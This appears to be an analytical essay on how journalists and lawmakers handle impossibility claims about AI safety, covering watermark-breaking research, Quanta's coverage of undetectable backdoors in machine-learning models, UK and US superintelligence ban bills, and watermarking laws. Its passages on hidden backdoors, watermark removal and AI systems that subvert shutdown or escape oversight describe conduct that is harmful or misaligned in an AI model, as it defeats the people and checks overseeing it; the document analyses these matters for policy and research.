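The Maryland result was experimental. The team said it "broke all of them", meaning the watermarks it attacked, and the headline on the university's own news item was only about "current" watermarks. Fox's headline writer broadened the claim to all possible watermarks.

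For text, the story relies on Wilkowski, who reportedly said no such process exists. But researchers had already published text watermarks by then, and Sadasivan and colleagues attacked one of them that year. The story quotes nobody who designs watermarks.

### Three recurring changes

Four cases are too few to judge the press as a whole, but three kinds of change turn up repeatedly in them.

OpEdNews and the October reports both turn a worst-case result into a claim about every case. The theorem is that every perfect-seeming checker fails on some program, but they present it as proof that nobody can establish the safety of any AI, although both include the words "universal" or "arbitrary" elsewhere.

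**"Not proved possible" sometimes becomes "proved impossible".** The change occurs within the Taylor & Francis press release. Fox's headline similarly presents the lack of a reliable watermark in 2023 as a permanent limit. Readers then have no reason to expect that further research could help.

The Max Planck headline omits the requirement that the machine be free to act whenever it is harmless, and Fox's headline omits the restriction to invisible marks in images. A reader who doesn't know these conditions can't tell whether either result applies to a particular safeguard or law.

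Researchers are partly responsible for this. Yampolskiy wrote that no safe design is possible, and the containment researchers chose their own title. Arvan himself wrote in Scientific American that his proof shows researchers can "never" reliably extrapolate from safe tests to situations in which a model has real power over people. A reporter could quote any of these researchers accurately and still mislead readers about what the mathematics proves. Asking another expert would guard against this better than checking the quotation.

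### How Quanta covered undetectable backdoors

When Quanta Magazine covered Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues' 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors, it quoted three computer scientists who were not among the paper's four authors. One of them, Aleksander Mądry of MIT, explained that the result is hard to extend to networks with many layers because one layer's behaviour cascades into the next.

The article treats the paper's two theorems separately. One covers clients who can only query a model, and the article states the cryptographic assumption behind it. The other covers clients who can examine the whole network, and the article says it applies only to "certain simple systems". It names one such system and explains that training adjusts only its final layer, whereas training a modern network adjusts all the weights, which might erase the hidden pattern. It presents extending the result to modern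 networks as the big open question.

Quanta's article was more careful on this point than the researchers' own summary. It also reports that the results remain mainly of theoretical interest. It quotes one of the researchers, Or Zamir, who didn't want people to conclude that they should stop using machine learning and pointed out that a defender might remove a backdoor without finding it.

Even so, the article states that no test based only on inputs and outputs could "ever" reveal the backdoor, while the theorem covers only tests that an examiner can run in a reasonable time. An attentive reader could work out this missing condition from the article's later explanation that the backdoor stays hidden because certain mathematical problems are hard to solve.

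## What lawmakers and officials have done with impossibility claims

In September 2026 legislators in London and Washington proposed bans on superintelligence. The sponsors argue that nobody knows how to control such a system, and they define the systems they would ban by their capabilities. Neither proposal depends on a proof that control is impossible, though somebody may well have cited one in the many thousands of pages of hearings, debates and written evidence on AI.

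Laws on AI-generated content have had to deal with technical limits more directly, because they require companies to use particular kinds of technology.

### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September. ControlAI wrote it with help from a parliamentary lawyer, Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. ControlAI's published draft, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police.

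This definition depends on a system's power, so a system that could defeat the army would be illegal even if it always obeyed its owner. A developer charged with intentionally building one could not argue in defense that voluntary safety measures had reduced the risk. In deciding whether a developer had been reckless, a court would consider any extra precautions except those meant to manage a superintelligence once it existed. So the ban doesn't require proof that control is impossible, and proof that control works would not be a defense.

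There may be one exception. The definition covers a system that "can cause serious damage", so a developer might argue that a machine sealed in a secure box can't cause such damage and is therefore legal. A court that accepted this argument would need evidence about whether the box is secure. The containment theorem would help little, because it doesn't show that a machine can escape.

Sobel told the Commons that "no company, government or individual knows how" to keep superintelligent AI under human control, according to Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. He followed this claim about present knowledge with a prediction about any such system, calling superintelligence "a force so uncontrollable" that it would endanger national security. He offered no proof of this prediction in the quoted remarks.

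The draft has no clause that would end the ban if somebody learned how to control a superintelligence, but Parliament can repeal a law at any time. The claim that control is unsolved can therefore support a statutory ban with no end date, though not one that is meant to be permanent.

Much of the draft is about detecting progress towards superintelligence. It names four "precursor skills" for ministers to specify: carrying out cyberattacks, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology. Developers would have to take precautions against materially improving these skills. An improvement would count as material if an expert in evaluating AI, using the evidence reasonably available at the time, would consider it meaningful. Regulations could name particular tests as evidence of an improvement, but not conclusive evidence.

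Before imposing precautions, the minister would have to publish the reasons for thinking they provide "a reasonable degree of assurance". The draft uses the same phrase for checking whether other countries comply with an international ban. Individuals would have a defence if they did not intend to take part in an offence, could not reasonably have known they were doing so, and had taken all reasonable steps to avoid it.

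The draft ban does not require certainty from its enforcers. It also gives tests an important role, although Miotti considers pre-deployment evaluations inadequate against superintelligence. These positions are compatible because the draft uses tests mostly to find dangerous abilities, not to establish that a system is safe.

The draft would also let inspectors test a system without the company watching, and forbid the company to keep a copy of the test. These powers are consistent with Gumbau Mezquita's proof, which gives a reason to keep test inputs secret. But the draft doesn't mention the proof, and examiners were keeping exam papers secret long before there was a theorem about it.

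The bill is unlikely to become law. The government said it would not support it but was considering narrower measures on national security, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* on the day Sobel introduced the bill. Bills from individual MPs rarely pass without government support, and MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that MPs often propose them to draw attention to an issue. If that was the aim, the bill has had some success, since more than 70 parliamentarians publicly asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to adopt it, according to Miotti.

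### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and unveiled the bill on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI.

The ban would apply to two kinds of system, according to the sponsors' one-page summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The first kind includes systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second includes systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government.

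*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, describes the target as "machines humans cannot control". But the definition in the summary doesn't mention control. An AI that matched people at a broad range of tasks would be illegal even if it obeyed every order to shut down. The sponsors therefore need either the premise that people cannot control machines this capable or another reason to ban the controllable ones.

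Under the summary's wording, a court might decide that some existing models were already illegal. The sponsors' later press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes a system that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains". A company could much more easily argue that its model falls outside that wording.

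The words "easily be modified" would also make compliance harder to establish. If a tester raised a model to human level with a week of extra training, the model would clearly be covered. But a failed attempt would not show that the model was exempt, because a more skilled tester might still succeed.

The pause would last until a new federal agency had set clear rules and a process for reviewing models, so it could end before anyone had solved the control problem. After that, developers would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems. According to the summary, the agency's rules and reviews are meant to "ensure" that development is safe and secure. If "ensure" meant taking reasonable measures, the agency could approve models based on tests and other evidence, but if it meant a guarantee, the agency could never approve anything.

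The agency would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands. A model that no longer resists shutdown in any test may have lost the ability or may only have stopped showing it, so the agency would have to decide how much evidence was enough to treat the ability as removed.

The press release says nobody can "fully predict or control" AI. This is true of most complicated things, and the sponsors' case depends more on the possible consequences. Some of the bill's supporters at AI companies argue the same way. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Someone with this view can support the ban because of the risk, without believing disaster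 is certain.

When the sponsors unveiled the bill, the Los Angeles Times reported that it faced "long odds" in the Republican-controlled Congress. President Trump had resisted calls for more government oversight. Miotti writes that ControlAI has also shown a separate draft to congressional offices in both parties. That draft would prohibit superintelligence without slowing the rest of AI.

### Warnings and definitions

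American bills often begin with findings, in which Congress states the facts that justify a law. A legislator could cite an impossibility theorem there. Sanders's earlier bill in Congress, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. Its findings include warnings from experts and industry leaders. *Section by Section* (2026), a summary of the bill, quotes Elon Musk's remark that AI is like "summoning the demon" and a warning from Anthropic's Dario Amodei about "almost unimaginable power".

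British peers have used similar evidence. On 8 January 2026 Lord Fairfax told the House of Lords that Britain might have only about five years to protect itself from the risks of superintelligence, including extinction. Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026) has the text of the debate. Three weeks later Lord Hunt pointed out that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined in. "We should take him at his word," Hunt said, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 29th January 2026* (2026).

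Hassabis's offer is evidence that companies find it hard to slow down alone, which is a good reason for governments to get involved, but it isn't evidence that control is impossible. Warnings from people who build AI are still more useful to a legislator than a theorem in one respect, because they are about the systems that companies are building.

Sobel has also argued for an amendment that would put superintelligence into law in a different way. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* quotes the amendment's definition, which covers AI systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". Every superintelligence can escape human oversight by this definition, so the definition doesn't show whether a very intelligent machine would be able to escape. A regulator would have to find that out for each system before deciding whether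 the definition applied.

In his article for PoliticsHome, Sobel presents superintelligence mainly as a threat to national security. Governments routinely act on such threats without proof, for example by paying for air defences before anyone has shown that an attack would succeed.

### Laws that ask too much of a watermark

Official texts conflict most clearly with technical limits in proposals on AI-generated content. In *AI Watermarking*, Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) studied 49 official documents from the US and the EU, published between January 2022 and 3 January 2025. They found the documents by searching legislation trackers and government websites for terms such as "watermark", "provenance" and "deepfakes".

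Of the remaining documents, 43 were bills or laws: 32 from 18 US states, ten from Congress, and the EU AI Act. The other six included executive orders and official guidance. Two researchers first worked through 31 documents together in six rounds, developing 56 labels for things such as a bill's purpose, the technology it mentioned and the penalties it imposed. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 (kappa allows for agreement by chance, and 1 is perfect). They then labelled the rest separately and met to discuss anything new.

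Only seven of the 43 bills became law. Most of the others failed because a legislative session ended, so their failure doesn't show that lawmakers recognised technical problems. Louisiana's governor vetoed one bill, but the reasons were free speech concerns and a need for further study.

Twenty-six of the 43 required people who use AI to disclose it, often in political advertising. The theorems have little to do with this duty, since a campaign can print "made with AI" on a poster without any special technology. Fourteen required companies that provide AI models to meet broad demands about the models' output. These demands could be impossible to meet if a court read them literally.

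Fábrega and colleagues give the example of asking a model for a single vowel. A watermark can't hide a date and time in the model's choice among five answers, because that choice can carry at most about 2.3 bits of information and recording a particular minute of a single year takes about 19. A request for the opening sentence of *Moby-Dick* leaves the model no choice at all, so the company could only add a label at the end, which anyone could delete.

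This is a real impossibility result, although proving it takes only counting. Lawmakers can easily write a law that avoids this problem by stating the conditions under which a watermark must work. Computer scientists define watermarking methods in the same way, for instance by requiring them to work when the model has enough freedom in choosing its words.

Fábrega and colleagues make a similar point about California's SB 942, which requires hidden disclosures to include details such as the date and time of creation. They note that text watermarks can usually hold only a few bits. But SB 942 requires these disclosures only in images, audio and video, which have much more room for hidden information than text.

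Ten of the documents mentioned robustness, meaning that a mark should survive changes to the content, but none specified which changes. An Illinois bill, for example, would have required disclosures that are "permanent or unable to be easily removed". That wouldn't have helped a developer choose between a watermark that survives cropping but not compression and one that does the reverse.

Seven bills prohibited people from removing disclosures. Compressing an image or tidying the spaces in a text can sometimes destroy a watermark, so ordinary users could have broken the law by accident. Researchers who remove watermarks to test their strength could also have broken it. Only an Ohio bill required intent to conceal that the content came from AI. Adding such a requirement would protect most ordinary users, although a court might still find it hard to tell research from evasion.

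Of the fourteen bills that required some form of imperceptible disclosure, only two mentioned how anyone would detect it. Read literally, the other twelve would have allowed a watermark that nobody could find, which would be useless regardless of any impossibility theorem.

The search ended before most of the EU and Californian marking rules took effect, so these results describe what legislators proposed in the early years of generative AI. They don't show how regulators apply the rules now.

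### Combining marks in the EU

The European Commission commissioned *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content* (Fritz, 2026) to help it carry out the marking duty in Article 50. The study gives the views of Mario Fritz, an independent expert, which are not necessarily the Commission's. It concludes that several techniques are promising but that none is "a complete solution across all contexts". This is a judgement about existing methods and does not prove that a complete solution is impossible.

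He treats the weaknesses mainly as a reason to combine methods, since one can work where another fails. A provider might attach a signed record to an image, hide a watermark in its pixels and use separate software to look for signs of AI generation.

To make a signed record, the provider's software calculates a hash, a short code that depends on the entire image. It then uses a secret key to sign the hash together with information about how the image was made. If somebody changes the image without making a new record, the hash no longer matches, and checking software can detect the change. This protects well against forgery as long as the key stays secret.

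But somebody can remove the record. Many websites do so automatically to save space or protect privacy. Records under C2PA, the leading standard, often take up more than 10 kilobytes. An image without a record may have lost it or never had one. Fritz also explains that C2PA doesn't require anyone to verify the information before signing it, so a validly signed record can contain a false statement.

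A watermark can help because it is in the image itself. Suppose the record survives on 40% of shared images, the watermark survives on 80%, and the two losses are independent. At least one mark would then survive on 88%. This is a useful improvement if websites remove the marks by accident, but someone who wants to deceive people can try to remove both.

Combining methods can also increase false accusations. Suppose a detector that doesn't rely on watermarks wrongly flags 2% of human-made images, and a watermark detector wrongly flags 1%. A platform that acts on either result could wrongly flag up to 3%. It could reduce this by acting only when both detectors flag an image, but it would then miss more AI images. Fritz lists trade-offs between effectiveness, privacy, accessibility and cost among the main considerations.

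Article 50 already requires robustness only as far as technically feasible, so the study doesn't need to recommend a lower legal standard to accommodate these problems.

### Drafting around a limit

These texts use four main ways of dealing with something that nobody can do perfectly.

| Approach | Example | How it deals with the limit | Link to an impossibility claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility clause | Article 50(2) and SB 942 | Requires only what technology allows | Acknowledges technical limits, but cites no theorem |
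| Layered methods | Fritz's study | Uses one method where another fails | Responds to weaknesses in existing methods |
| Duty of care | Recklessness test in ControlAI's draft | Judges what a developer did, not whether it removed all risk | Happens to fit |
| Evidence in place of proof | Expert judgement in ControlAI's draft | Allows decisions under uncertainty | Happens to fit |

These laws come closest to acknowledging an impossibility claim in their feasibility clauses. The drafters evidently thought perfect marks might be unachievable, but a series of broken watermarks would justify the clauses as well as a proof would. Zhang and colleagues published their theorem on strong watermarking in 2023, before the EU and California adopted their rules, but that doesn't show that any drafter relied on it.

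Six of the bills that Fábrega and colleagues examined had such a clause. They point out that what it requires can change, because a watermark that complies this year may not comply once somebody invents a better one. This is partly intentional, since a fixed standard would soon be too weak. A more serious problem is that "as robust as technically feasible" could require robustness no matter how much it degrades the image. The most robust visible watermark would cover the whole picture. No court is likely to require that, but companies still need to know how much quality they must sacrifice.

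Legislators can let a standards body decide what a watermark must survive. Ten of the 43 bills and laws asked government agencies to develop standards. An agency could require, for example, that a watermark survive ordinary compression and a crop that removes a quarter of the picture, and it could update these requirements without a new law. Companies would then have a test they can pass, even though no watermark survives everything.

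Duties of care, like the one in the final version of SB 1047, are much older than computer science. Under the British draft, a developer would be reckless if it ignored a substantial risk of developing a superintelligence, or went ahead when a reasonable person with the same knowledge and resources would not have. SB 1047 adopted reasonable care as its standard after Ng objected that nobody can prevent all misuse, but other objections could also explain the change.

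A duty of care could work like a temporary ban. If a mistake could kill everyone and nobody knew of an adequate precaution, a careful developer might have to stop until somebody found one. Courts usually apply the duty only after the harm, but the British draft would also let ministers suspend an activity if they reasonably believed that it broke the law and could contribute to a superintelligence.

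S. 2938, a US Senate bill reproduced by Congress.wiki, would set up a federal programme to test advanced AI, so that regulatory decisions are made "on the basis of empirical testing". This wording is compatible with the unverifiability theorems because it doesn't require proof. But the bill doesn't settle whether a model with inconclusive results may stay on the market, as under the EU's rules, or must be held back, as it would be if the law required an accepted safety case. For superintelligence, that choice may matter more than the quality of the tests.
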